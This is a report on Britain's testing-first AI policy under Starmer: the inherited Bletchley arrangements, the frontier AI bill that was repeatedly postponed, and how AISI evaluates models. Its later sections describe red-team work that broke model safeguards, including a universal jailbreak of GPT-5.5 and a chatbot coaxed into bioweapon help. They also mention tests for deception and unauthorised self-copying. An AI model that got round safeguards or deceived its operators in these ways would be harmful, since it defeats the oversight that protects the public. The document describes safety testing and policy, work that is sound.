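# Britain's preference for testing AI over banning it under the Starmer government, 2024 to 2026

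## What Labour inherited in July 2024

Since 2023 the British government has dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, mainly by testing it. A state institute examines models that companies agree to share, sometimes before their public release, and reports its findings to ministers, the companies and sometimes the public. The Conservative government that set this up did not ask companies to obtain a licence before training or releasing a model. This report calls the arrangement the evaluation-first approach, which means testing models and publishing or sharing the findings before, or instead of, setting binding limits on building and releasing them. Prohibition, at the other end of the range, is a legal ban on building, possessing, releasing or using a kind of AI system.

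Rishi Sunak's Conservative government devised the approach, and Keir Starmer's Labour government took it over after the general election of July 2024. Starmer remained prime minister until 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced him. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for AI policy throughout Starmer's term, and the Burnham government then abolished it. Peter Kyle led the department as technology secretary from July 2024 until the reshuffle of September 2025, when Liz Kendall replaced him and Kanishka Narayan replaced Feryal Clark as AI minister.

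### Rules for uses, none for models

The older half of what Labour inherited was point-of-use regulation, in which existing regulators oversee how people use AI but not how companies build the models. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of intended policy) published in March 2023, justifies this approach on the grounds that risk depends on where AI is used. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that a chatbot summarising a long article presents very different risks from the same technology giving medical advice.

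Under the scheme Labour inherited, existing regulators, who knew their sectors, would apply five principles within their remits: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The previous government planned no new AI regulator and at first gave the principles no legal force. It expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles once Parliament had time to legislate, but would drop that plan if the scheme worked without a law.

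*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the preference for regulating AI at the point of use back to 2018, when Theresa May was prime minister. By 2023 the technology had changed. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and the government acknowledged in its white paper that foundation models, large models on which other firms build many different products, might not fit the scheme, but judged it premature to act. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, objected that the plan amounted to a complete failure to regulate development wherever no regulator existed. The government conceded much of his point within a year.

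### Bletchley and the founding of the institute

The newer part of what Labour inherited began as an industrial project. In April 2023 ministers created a Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million, to build Britain's own AI capabilities and spread the use of reliable models. The emphasis then shifted towards safety. In May the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak and discussed the risk that AI could threaten human existence. In June the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who had publicly called for slower AI development, became the taskforce's chair, and in September it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Tevye Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. Viscount Camrose, then AI minister, accepted that the tone of the white paper had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but denied that its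 substance had, in evidence to the House of Lords printed in the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Large language models* (2023).

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October 2023, Sunak (2023) made the clearest case for testing. He argued that only the developers were testing the safety of their models, that nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Yet Britain would not "rush to regulate", which he called "a point of principle", because the government presumed in favour of innovation. He also argued that legislators could hardly write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He therefore announced an AI Safety Institute so that the state could learn to examine the models before regulating them.

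A week later Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its best-known product, the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November, recorded a shared view of the opportunities and risks of AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it, as did the European Union. The smaller meeting the next day mattered more for British policy. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what that meeting agreed, lists ten national governments, but not China's, along with the European Union and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

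These participants accepted that someone outside the companies should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before and after deployment. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this "a landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. The statement is worded more loosely. Governments "plan" to invest in testing and "will plan to" collaborate, and the participants express a "shared ambition" to carry out what they discussed. The statement sets no date by which a company must hand over a model, does not explain what access means in practice, and includes no consequence for a company that declines.

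In the statement, governments recognised a growing role in ensuring external evaluation of models "developed within their countries". Most frontier models are American. The statement preserved the responsibilities of countries where companies only deploy a model, but it gave Britain no special right to examine a model built in California. Britain's ability to do so depended on the companies' goodwill and on its partnership with the United States.

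The same day the government launched the AI Safety Institute, known as AISI, which put the taskforce on a permanent footing. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to make sure that sudden leaps in the technology caught neither Britain nor the rest of the world off guard. It would evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Early evaluations were to cover four areas:

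- help that a model might give to someone planning a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon, and other dual-use capabilities;
- effects on society, such as manipulation, bias and damage to trust in institutions;
- the strength of the safeguards around a model, including whether a determined attacker can break them;
- abilities that could lead to loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself without permission.

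The founding paper also states that AISI was not a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe, because its evaluations might miss the limits of a model's capabilities, and it would not be responsible for release decisions. If its testers found something dangerous, they would raise it with the developer and with other parts of government. Camrose put the budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or about £400 million in total, provided the institute could show that it was adding value. Such a large budget for a body that could not block a model's release suggests that ministers expected knowledge alone to be valuable.

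### What Sunak's government said about binding rules

In February 2024 the Conservative government responded to the public consultation on its white paper. The response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which shares its main title with the white paper, went further towards legislation than Sunak's speech had. It states that "some mandatory measures will ultimately be required across all jurisdictions". Ministers expected every country to want, "in time", targeted compulsory rules on the design, development and deployment of highly capable general-purpose systems. They said Britain would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

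The response argues that regulating AI at the point of use leaves a gap. A general-purpose model can be used in healthcare, recruitment and finance at once, so it doesn't fit within any single regulator's remit, and a flaw in it can do harm in all three. Existing law tends to apply to the last firm in the supply chain. In the response's hypothetical example, an accountancy practice buys a recruitment tool that a second company built on a foreign company's foundation model, and the tool discriminates against applicants. Equality law would be hard to enforce against anyone but the accountants, who are the least able to inspect or repair the model. New duties on the developer might deal with such risks better.

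The UK government also outlined what those duties could be. They would apply to the few companies building the most powerful general-purpose systems. Ministers would identify these systems using adjustable thresholds that combined the computing power used in training with measured capabilities in risky fields. Developers might have to disclose information about training data, manage risks to a set standard, meet rules on corporate governance, or act against misuse and unfair bias. The government left some questions open, including at what stage it might be necessary to pause a model's development.

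The government could introduce compulsory measures only if it decided that existing protections were no longer adequate and that it had found a targeted remedy. It also had to lack confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures effectively, and to conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. Finally, it had to be confident that compulsion would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

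A government could find one of these conditions unmet for a very long time. The response sets no date, contains no draft clauses and lets ministers alone decide whether it is time to legislate. But its reasoning supports eventual legislation. Ministers admitted that competition between developers might strain voluntary compliance, that commercial incentives might diverge from the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to govern if more firms reached the frontier. They described AISI's work as fundamental to informing the regulatory framework. By the Conservatives' own account, testing came before binding rules and would help to shape them, but they left Labour to settle whether it would replace those rules in practice.

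The House of Commons technology committee had grown impatient for AI legislation before Labour took office. In August 2023 it asked for a narrow AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, the speech in which the government lists its planned legislation, but none was included. The committee published its final report as the 2024 election approached. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the committee wanted the next government to report every quarter on whether the conditions for legislating had been met, and worried that AISI might have trouble getting access to unreleased models without legal powers. It also considered the £10 million that ministers had found to prepare regulators for AI. Split evenly among the fourteen regulators asked to publish AI plans, the money would give each a sum equal to about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in the United Kingdom.

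In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul, where leading developers voluntarily agreed to write and apply safety frameworks, which are internal rules for keeping the risks from frontier systems tolerable. Ritchie and colleagues name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI among these developers. The Seoul commitments went further than those made at Bletchley because they covered how developers run their own businesses as well as whom they let inspect their systems, but they were no more enforceable.

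By July 2024, the European Union and the United States had adopted legal duties for developers of the most advanced AI models, while Britain had no comparable duties. The EU's AI Act, passed in March 2024, set obligations for providers of general-purpose models and created a special category for the largest. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models beyond the existing frontier to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. Britain had the best-funded testing body of the three.

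### The five parts of the approach

What Labour took over was a bundle of separate choices, and a government could abandon one while keeping the rest.

1. Access is voluntary. A developer lets AISI examine a model by agreement and can refuse without breaking the law.
2. The state neither licenses nor bans models. A company may train and release one without permission, and AISI has no veto.
3. Regulation applies at the point of use, through the sector regulators and the laws they already enforce.
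4. Shared science comes before treaties. At Bletchley countries agreed to support an international report on the state of the evidence, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its remit excluded policy recommendations. The idea was that governments which could agree on the facts might later agree on rules.
5. Britain works in partnership with the United States. Sunak credited the testing agreement to a joint decision with Vice President Kamala Harris to found an institute in each country. Eight of the ten companies at the Bletchley testing session were American, and a ninth, Google DeepMind, is a London laboratory with an American owner.

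Some of these choices depend on others. Voluntary access to American models is easier to keep while Washington favours it, and because there is no licensing, AISI needs a company's consent to get access. Other choices are independent. Parliament could give AISI a statutory footing, by establishing it or setting its duties in an Act, and still leave companies free to refuse access. It could also compel access for testing without requiring licences.

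### Four tests of a doctrine

A policy can last for years because nobody has had the time or courage to change it. Calling it a doctrine means claiming that governments keep it deliberately and would continue to do so if circumstances changed. Four tests help distinguish a doctrine from a policy that persists by default.

Sunak announced as a principle that Britain should not hurry to regulate AI, and four months later his ministers set out the conditions under which they would legislate. He did not go further and declare a standing preference for testing over binding rules.

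Britain can be said to prefer testing AI to banning it only if both main parties do. In July 2024 this looked doubtful, since Labour had just won an election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the most powerful models. If Labour then kept the previous government's policy, that would be some evidence that the parties agreed, but weak evidence if its ministers kept saying they intended to change it.

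The preference for testing AI over banning it has to survive a change of leader. Prime ministers bring their own advisers, priorities and friendships with technology companies, and a policy that depends on those tends to end when they leave. The move from Sunak to Starmer is one test of this, though the governing party changed at the same time. Burnham's arrival in 2026 is a test within one party.

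The strongest evidence that a government believes in testing AI rather than banning it is that it keeps to this policy when doing so becomes difficult. Leaving frontier developers unregulated was easy for a British government that wanted American investment and good relations with Washington, so that choice reveals little about its convictions. The policy becomes harder to keep when a company withholds a model that AISI wants to examine, or when a model does serious damage and voters ask why no law prevented it.

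## The frontier AI bill that was promised and postponed

Labour first promised binding rules for frontier developers on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. Companies would have to report to the government before training a model above a certain level of capability, and would have to run safety tests with independent oversight. Labour was responding to Rishi Sunak, who had said he would not rush to regulate, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023).

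Peter Kyle, then the shadow technology secretary, returned to the plan in a February 2024 interview. Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported him as saying that Labour would move "from a voluntary code to a statutory code" and require companies developing powerful AI to release all their test data. The voluntary code was the understanding on testing reached at Bletchley. Kyle argued that legislators had fallen behind on social media and that Labour did not intend to let that happen again. According to Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*, the law would also have required companies to tell officials if they planned to build a system above a certain level of capability.

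On 21 February Kyle told the Commons that ministers had accepted that every country would need mandatory reporting of frontier AI, a stronger version of the Conservatives' recent concession about mandatory measures. He said the United States and the EU had already acted, and asked why the technology secretary was "waiting for a Labour Government to keep this country safe." The exchange appears in *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the parliamentary record.

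He sounded more accommodating by the summer. On 12 June 2024, three weeks before the election, he told London Tech Week that Labour would keep AISI, put it on a statutory footing and require frontier laboratories to release their safety data. But he also said that the law would cover "the standards that are already in the voluntary code", which Labour did not want to disrupt (Davies, 2024, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*). As described, the law would mostly have enforced promises that companies had already made.

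The manifesto, published the same month, was shorter and sounded tougher. In a single sentence, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" at the frontier of the technology and a ban on making sexually explicit deepfakes, Computer Weekly reported. The ban concerned a use of AI, and the manifesto did not say what the binding regulation would require.

### July 2024: a promise without a bill

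On 17 July 2024, King Charles announced that the new government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful AI models. In the official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the titles of planned bills appear in square brackets after the sentences that announce them, but no title follows the sentence on AI. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the programme included more than 35 bills, but that the government had not proposed any specific law on AI.

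Press reports had led lawyers to expect an AI bill. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the Bird & Bird lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond, pointed out that the background notes to the speech did not describe one either. They guessed that ministers had not yet had time to work out the detail, a reasonable guess less than two weeks after a change of government. Starmer had enough votes to pass a bill, with a working majority of 180 according to Pinsent Masons.

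Nine days later Kyle, now technology secretary, strengthened the commitment in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). The government would legislate in line with its manifesto, and the law would give AISI a permanent remit. The rules would bind only the few companies developing the most powerful models, focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today", and create no new duties for people who use AI. Kyle presented the plan partly as good for business, because it would end uncertainty for developers and strengthen public trust. He promised a consultation "shortly".

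In the same statement, Kyle announced that he had appointed Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to write a plan for growing the AI sector. Clifford's plan came out in January 2025, but the consultation had still not appeared in the spring of 2026.

### What the bill was to contain

No draft of the bill reached the public, so accounts of its contents rely on what ministers said and what their colleagues told journalists. Kyle gave his fullest account as a minister at a *Financial Times* conference on 6 November 2024. He said the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", and that the bill would make such agreements with leading developers legally binding. It would also turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day, to give it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against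 AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* reproduced the opening of the newspaper's report.

Accounts of that speech differ on timing. In the version Slashdot carried, Kyle promised to present the bill in the current parliament, which could last until 2029, while Tech Monitor reported that he would do so in the current parliamentary session. In both, he spoke of legislating within the next year.

Later press reports gave a more concrete version of the central duty, under which companies would have to hand over their models to AISI for testing. This version came from unnamed Labour sources and was never official policy, though it fits what Kyle had said about making the testing agreements binding. Neither he nor the sources explained whether AISI would have to see a model before its release, how long AISI could keep the model, or what would happen to a company that refused.

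Ministers had also not decided which models the law would cover. The consultation was to include that question, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The question is difficult because a threshold that covers only the strongest models in one year may cover dozens of ordinary ones two years later.

The idea of a narrow law had support outside the government. While officials were drafting the legislation, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, published a paper on it. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* praises regulation by sector as adaptable, but warns that many regulators lack the powers and expertise they need. It adds that Britain might need a more centralised way of finding and managing risks to public safety as frontier models improve.

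### January 2025: agreement that a law was needed

In December 2024, Margaret Jones, a technology minister in the House of Lords, said the next steps on the bill "may be not this side of Santa". In a parliamentary session at almost the same time, another minister admitted that much of the documentation was ready and was waiting for "sufficient attention", according to Krupa (2024), in *UK AI legislation could slip into 2025, minister suggests*. If the second minister was right, the delay lay with the people who had to approve the work.

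The government then repeated its commitment in writing. On 10 January 2025 it replied (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2025) to the report on AI governance that the Commons technology committee had published before the election. The committee had asked the next government to be ready to introduce an AI-specific law. Ministers agreed that Britain needed one and said they would shortly consult on binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

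The lawyer Tom Whittaker quotes a passage of the reply in which ministers said they would impose requirements on the development of the most powerful models (Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*). For the many other issues that AI raises, they wrote, existing regulators were "in most cases" best placed to apply rules, because they understood how people in their sectors used the technology. In January 2025, then, the government's policy included both a frontier law and regulation at the point of use.

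Ministers' plans for AISI were more modest than Kyle's speech in November had suggested. According to Whittaker's summary of their reply, a statutory footing would strengthen AISI's role in leading *voluntary* collaboration with developers. The committee had also asked the government to disclose any models that AISI had been unable to examine, and why. Ministers answered that many details of AISI's work with developers were commercially sensitive. The reply suggested that the bill would impose some obligations on companies, but did not make clear whether they would have to open their models to AISI.

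### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Three days after the reply to the committee, the UK government published Clifford's plan, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which made fifty recommendations. He called Britain's existing approach to regulation a strength that ministers should preserve. He also thought it "essential to act quickly" to clarify how the government would regulate frontier models, and said any such regulation should put first the capability, trust and collaboration that AISI had built with developers.

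The UK government responded the same day in a second document titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Ministers accepted the recommendation on AISI and said they would consult on the bill in spring 2025, the most precise date they ever gave for it. They also said they intended to make AISI a statutory body. The legislation was meant to give businesses certainty, "help kickstart growth", and protect the public from the critical risks of the next generation of models.

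Elsewhere in the plan, however, Clifford wanted Britain to be the best state partner for companies building frontier AI. He proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to invest in these companies and offer them data, computing power and help with recruitment. In exchange, the unit would secure influence over how frontier AI was governed. New legal duties on the same companies could complicate Britain's role as their investor and host. Clifford did not present partnership as a substitute for a law, but it gave ministers another way to gain influence, one the companies were likely to welcome.

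A year later the government had carried out only part of the recommendation on AISI. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report of 29 January 2026, ministers claimed to have met 38 of the 50 actions. Under regulation and safety, they listed £240 million for AISI, its more than 100 researchers and the 30 frontier models it had tested. They did not mention the frontier bill, the consultation or the plan to make AISI a statutory body.

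### The postponements

Ministers rarely explained the delays in public. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) noted that in March 2025 the government would say only that it remained committed to legislation and would consult in due course. Most of the reasons come from unnamed sources who spoke to the *Guardian*. Other outlets relayed their remarks, including Computing in *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* and, for the June 2025 report, Tech Monitor. The fullest account of the last months before the 2026 King's Speech is Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, written about two months before the event by a critic, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, who had an AI bill of his own. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) described the outcome for the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

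| Date | What happened | Reason given | What ministers promised next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2024 | The King's Speech promises legislation but names no bill | None | A consultation "shortly" | UK government; UK Parliament |
| December 2024 | The year ends with no bill and no consultation | Papers largely ready, but awaiting "sufficient attention" | A consultation in spring 2025 | Krupa; UK government |
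| Early 2025 | The bill slips to summer 2025 at the earliest | Unnamed sources: fear of an American backlash, and of making Britain less attractive to AI companies | A consultation "in due course" | Computing; Simmons & Simmons |
| June 2025 | A wider bill takes the place of the narrow one, at least a year away | A government source: the wider bill could also settle copyright | A bill in the next session, after a King's Speech expected around May 2026 | Tech Monitor |
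| Autumn 2025 | An expected consultation does not appear | None recorded | Nothing dated | Computer Weekly |
| March 2026 | Holmes sees no sign of an AI bill for the next session | None; Holmes calls the policy "wait and see" | Nothing dated | Computer Weekly |
| 13 May 2026 | The King's Speech contains no AI bill | None recorded | Nothing dated | Jones |

Sources from early 2025 disagree about how much of the bill existed. A senior Labour figure said there were still "no hard proposals", while a second source said that officials had prepared a bill before Christmas but ministers were reluctant to introduce it. The second account is more likely, since the minister admitted in December that most of the papers were ready. In that case, a political choice delayed the narrow bill more than drafting difficulties did. How much Washington influenced that choice is a separate question. Outsiders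 already doubted the bill's prospects. In March, the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) put its arrival in summer 2025, "if at all".

The delay also undercut the government's own case. Kyle had argued in July 2024 that legislation would help developers by ending uncertainty, but for the next two years companies knew that Britain intended to regulate them without knowing how. That is arguably worse for investment than either a clear law or a clear decision not to legislate.

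### How copyright entered the bill

Developers train models on large quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and British law had not settled their dispute with the creative industries over when they needed permission. At first ministers kept this dispute separate from the frontier bill. Feryal Clark, the AI minister, made that separation less clear at Labour's conference in September 2024, when she said she was "in the process of bringing forward legislation" on the use of copyrighted material in training. She later corrected herself and said the government was holding round tables to seek an agreement, as Taylor Wessing's *New UK government new AI legislation* (2024) recounts.

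In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright. In his plan the next month, Clifford urged ministers to make the rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the EU's. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, from the same month, still treats the frontier bill, the status of AISI and the copyright consultation as separate pieces of work.

In June 2025 the AI bill became linked to a dispute over copyright. Ministers had favoured letting developers train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out, and musicians including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush had backed campaigns against the idea. The House of Lords was in a standoff with the government over copyright in a separate data bill. A government source told the *Guardian* that ministers could use a wider AI bill "to find a solution on copyright", with work to start in earnest once the data bill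 had passed. Tech Monitor reported that Kyle also promised MPs a cross-party parliamentary group on the subject.

This eased the immediate quarrel, because ministers could tell the Lords that they would deal with copyright later, but it set back the frontier bill. A law for a handful of developers now had to wait for a settlement between the technology industry and the publishing, music and film industries. The data bill became law as the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which removed the obstacle the source had named. No AI bill followed, which suggests that copyright better explains why the narrow bill was postponed in 2025 than why nothing had replaced it a year later.

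### How ministers' answers changed

Members of Parliament can put written questions to ministers, who must reply on the record. Three replies about frontier AI, given over thirteen months, show that the government changed its position without announcing it.

On 31 March 2025 Clark answered a question about giving AISI regulatory powers, including enforcement powers, without saying whether it should have them. She said the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems, was refining its proposals, and would hold a public consultation in due course (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

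On 18 July 2025 Clark answered nearly the same question, whether the technology secretary planned to give AISI statutory powers. This time, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), she mentioned neither legislation nor a consultation. She wrote that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use" and that expert regulators were best placed to do it. This had been part of the government's position in January, but she left out the other part, on the most powerful models, which the question was about.

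Clark cited the Action Plan as her authority. Her last sentence, on regulation that can "fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI", closely follows one of Clifford's. But Clifford's chapter on regulation does not use the phrase "point of use", and a few lines after the sentence Clark borrowed, he asks ministers to act quickly on rules for frontier models. Ministers had repeated the plan's general praise of light regulation and left out its specific advice.

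Lord Vallance, the science minister, still said that same summer that the government was committed to AI legislation, according to the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025). Olney had asked when the government would publish its consultation on frontier AI and had received Clark's stock answer about regulators instead of a date. She also recalled Kyle's warning that losing control of advanced AI systems would be "catastrophic". Liz Kendall had just replaced Kyle when Olney wrote the article in September 2025, and Olney urged Kendall to bring the bill forward.

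By 28 April 2026 ministers had a defence for not passing a law. An MP had asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies developed AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, Clark's successor, replied that the "vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use. He then described AISI's voluntary testing of models before release, not the compulsory assessment before development that the MP had asked about. AISI had tested over 30 models, he wrote in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and its findings led to "tangible changes" in models before their release.

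The commitment to legislate therefore disappeared from these answers between the end of March and the middle of July 2025, the same period in which a wider, later bill was reported. None of the three replies withdrew the promise. Both ministers said that most systems, or the vast majority, belong with existing regulators. That leaves room to legislate for the rest, and the obvious candidates are the models the bill was meant to cover. Holmes made a related point in March 2026, noting that the government itself had said it would need new primary legislation for frontier AI.

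### The King's Speech of May 2026

When the King opened the next session of Parliament on 13 May 2026, Starmer's ministers did plan laws that touched AI. The Regulating for Growth Bill included proposals for regulatory sandboxes, in which businesses try out products under supervision and controlled conditions. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports that the notes on the NHS Modernisation Bill also mention AI. The government also planned a legal framework for police use of facial recognition. The law firm DLA Piper concluded that the government had chosen to address AI through reforms of particular sectors rather than through a separate AI law.

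The sandbox bill resembles another of Clifford's proposals. He had suggested that ministers might create a central body to issue AI products with pilot licences that would override the rules of individual sectors. He had also called for the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models, but there was still no bill on them.

### Whether the bill would have banned anything

Judging by what Labour said about it, the narrow bill would have prohibited very little. Under the pledges of 2023 and 2024, a company would have had to report before training a model above a certain capability, but could then have gone ahead. It would also have had to disclose its test data, whatever the results. Making the AISI statutory would have made it harder for a later government to close, but would not by itself have restricted any developer.

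The duty to submit models for testing comes closest to a ban. If Parliament had required a test before release, a company that refused could not have lawfully sold its model in Britain, so the law would in effect have banned the release of untested models. That still falls well short of licensing, which would require a model to pass, because Kyle spoke only of binding companies to be tested. Computing's report describes AISI as vetting new models, a word that can suggest approval, but Kyle did not offer it a veto in any of the statements described here.

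Kyle's promise to legislate "the standards" in the voluntary code is less clear. If the law had also held developers to the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, it could have made it unlawful to release some models, on terms the companies had written themselves. Labour never said it wanted this, and Kyle said in the same speech that the law's purpose was the release of safety data. The Conservatives had gone slightly further by leaving open the question of pausing a model's development.

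The public would have accepted a stronger bill. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cited in Tech Monitor's report on the June 2025 delay, 88% of respondents thought the government should have the power to stop AI products that pose severe risks. As far as is known, the bill would not have created such a power over frontier models. When Starmer's government gave up the bill, it gave up compulsory testing, and AISI continued to examine models only when their developers agreed. This is poor evidence that the government had considered banning dangerous models and decided against it, because Labour had never proposed a ban.

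## How the institute tests models without legal powers

The understanding reached at Bletchley left open the details of the AI Security Institute's access to models, so the government has since made arrangements with individual companies. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. These memoranda set out what the parties intend to do and are not normally legally binding. The institute has also announced on its website a memorandum on joint research with Google DeepMind.

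When ministers talk about AISI's access, they mostly describe its access to these three companies' models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in July 2026 that AISI had evaluated all of the companies' core recent models, though he did not know about the first generation (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He made no such claim for Meta or xAI, which had also taken part in the testing session at Bletchley.

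### How a test works

The developer begins by giving AISI one or more checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model in development. AISI received two for GPT-5.5, which came out in spring 2026. OpenAI reported in the model's system card, the document describing how a developer tested a model, that one checkpoint was representative of the launch version and the other refused fewer requests about cyberattacks. Testers need the more compliant version to see what the model can do, and the launch version to see how much of that ability an ordinary user could reach. Customers can't buy the more compliant version, so AISI needs more from a company than an early copy of its product.

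AISI's simpler cyber tests are self-contained puzzles, graded from beginner to expert, in which the model must find a weakness in a system built for the purpose. The harder tests take place on a cyber range, an artificial computer network where the model has to link dozens of steps into a complete attack. AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for each puzzle, and uses these times to calculate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Experts have been timed on just over a third of the puzzles, and the other times are estimates.

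Other staff test whether a model's safeguards hold. *New York Times* reporters watched four of them try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused at first but eventually complied, according to the reporters' article, which The Indian Express republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

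Tests for loss of control examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends (alignment) and whether people could tell if it did not. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists AISI's work under four headings: cyber capability, the strength of the safeguards, alignment, and monitorability, which is how well an observer can follow the model's reasoning from the text it writes as it works.

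Narayan listed the risks that AISI examines as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. He left out effects on society, one of the four areas in AISI's founding paper. AISI still does some research on these effects, including a study published in *Science* of how AI models persuade people.

About 100 people work at AISI, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Reports of its funding vary because they cover different periods. The *New York Times* gives a total of £360 million, while Mint's *AI oversight* reports a £240 million award in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. Conservative ministers had promised almost exactly that annual amount in 2023. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receives about $10 million a year.

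### Who sees the results

The developer sees AISI's findings while it can still change the model. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, told the *New York Times* that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. AISI also shares its understanding of the risks with the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which use it to protect critical infrastructure. Narayan told another committee that AISI also often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

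The public sees only part of what AISI finds. By early 2026 it had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had reported on 22 others without naming them, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. That spring it published cyber results for two more named models. Other findings appear in system cards, where the developer writes and controls the summary. These summaries can still be informative. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for example, includes AISI's unwelcome judgement that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own.

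Outsiders therefore find it hard to check the government's main claim for the system, that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" before release. Evidence of what developers had changed after AISI's tests, and whether any had declined to make a change, would settle it, but ministers resisted disclosing this in January 2025 on grounds of commercial sensitivity.

### What happens after a bad result

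AISI cannot delay or stop a release, whatever it finds. It can pass on a warning and "suggest mitigations", as Narayan put it in his written answer of April 2026, published on Parallel Parliament, but the developer decides whether to adopt them and when to launch.

AISI's testers took six hours, for example, to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole class of requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that AISI could not check how well the final safeguards held up because the version it had was misconfigured. The test led to changes, which supports the government's claim, but AISI had no power to make OpenAI wait until it was clear whether they had worked.

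No other British regulator has a general power to block a model. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Narayan which regulators could prevent the deployment of an AI system that posed significant risks (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He could point only to conditions in data protection law on automated decisions, and said that most other regulators checked compliance after release. When she compared AI with medicines, which need approval before sale, he answered that AI was more like the internet. He thought AISI's work before release, combined with enforcement afterwards, was "an appropriate starting position".

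The companies' own promises could still stop a launch. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen firms agreed not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. A company might conclude from a bad AISI result that its system was too risky to launch. However, each company sets its own risk threshold and judges whether it has crossed it.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April and May 2026

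Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

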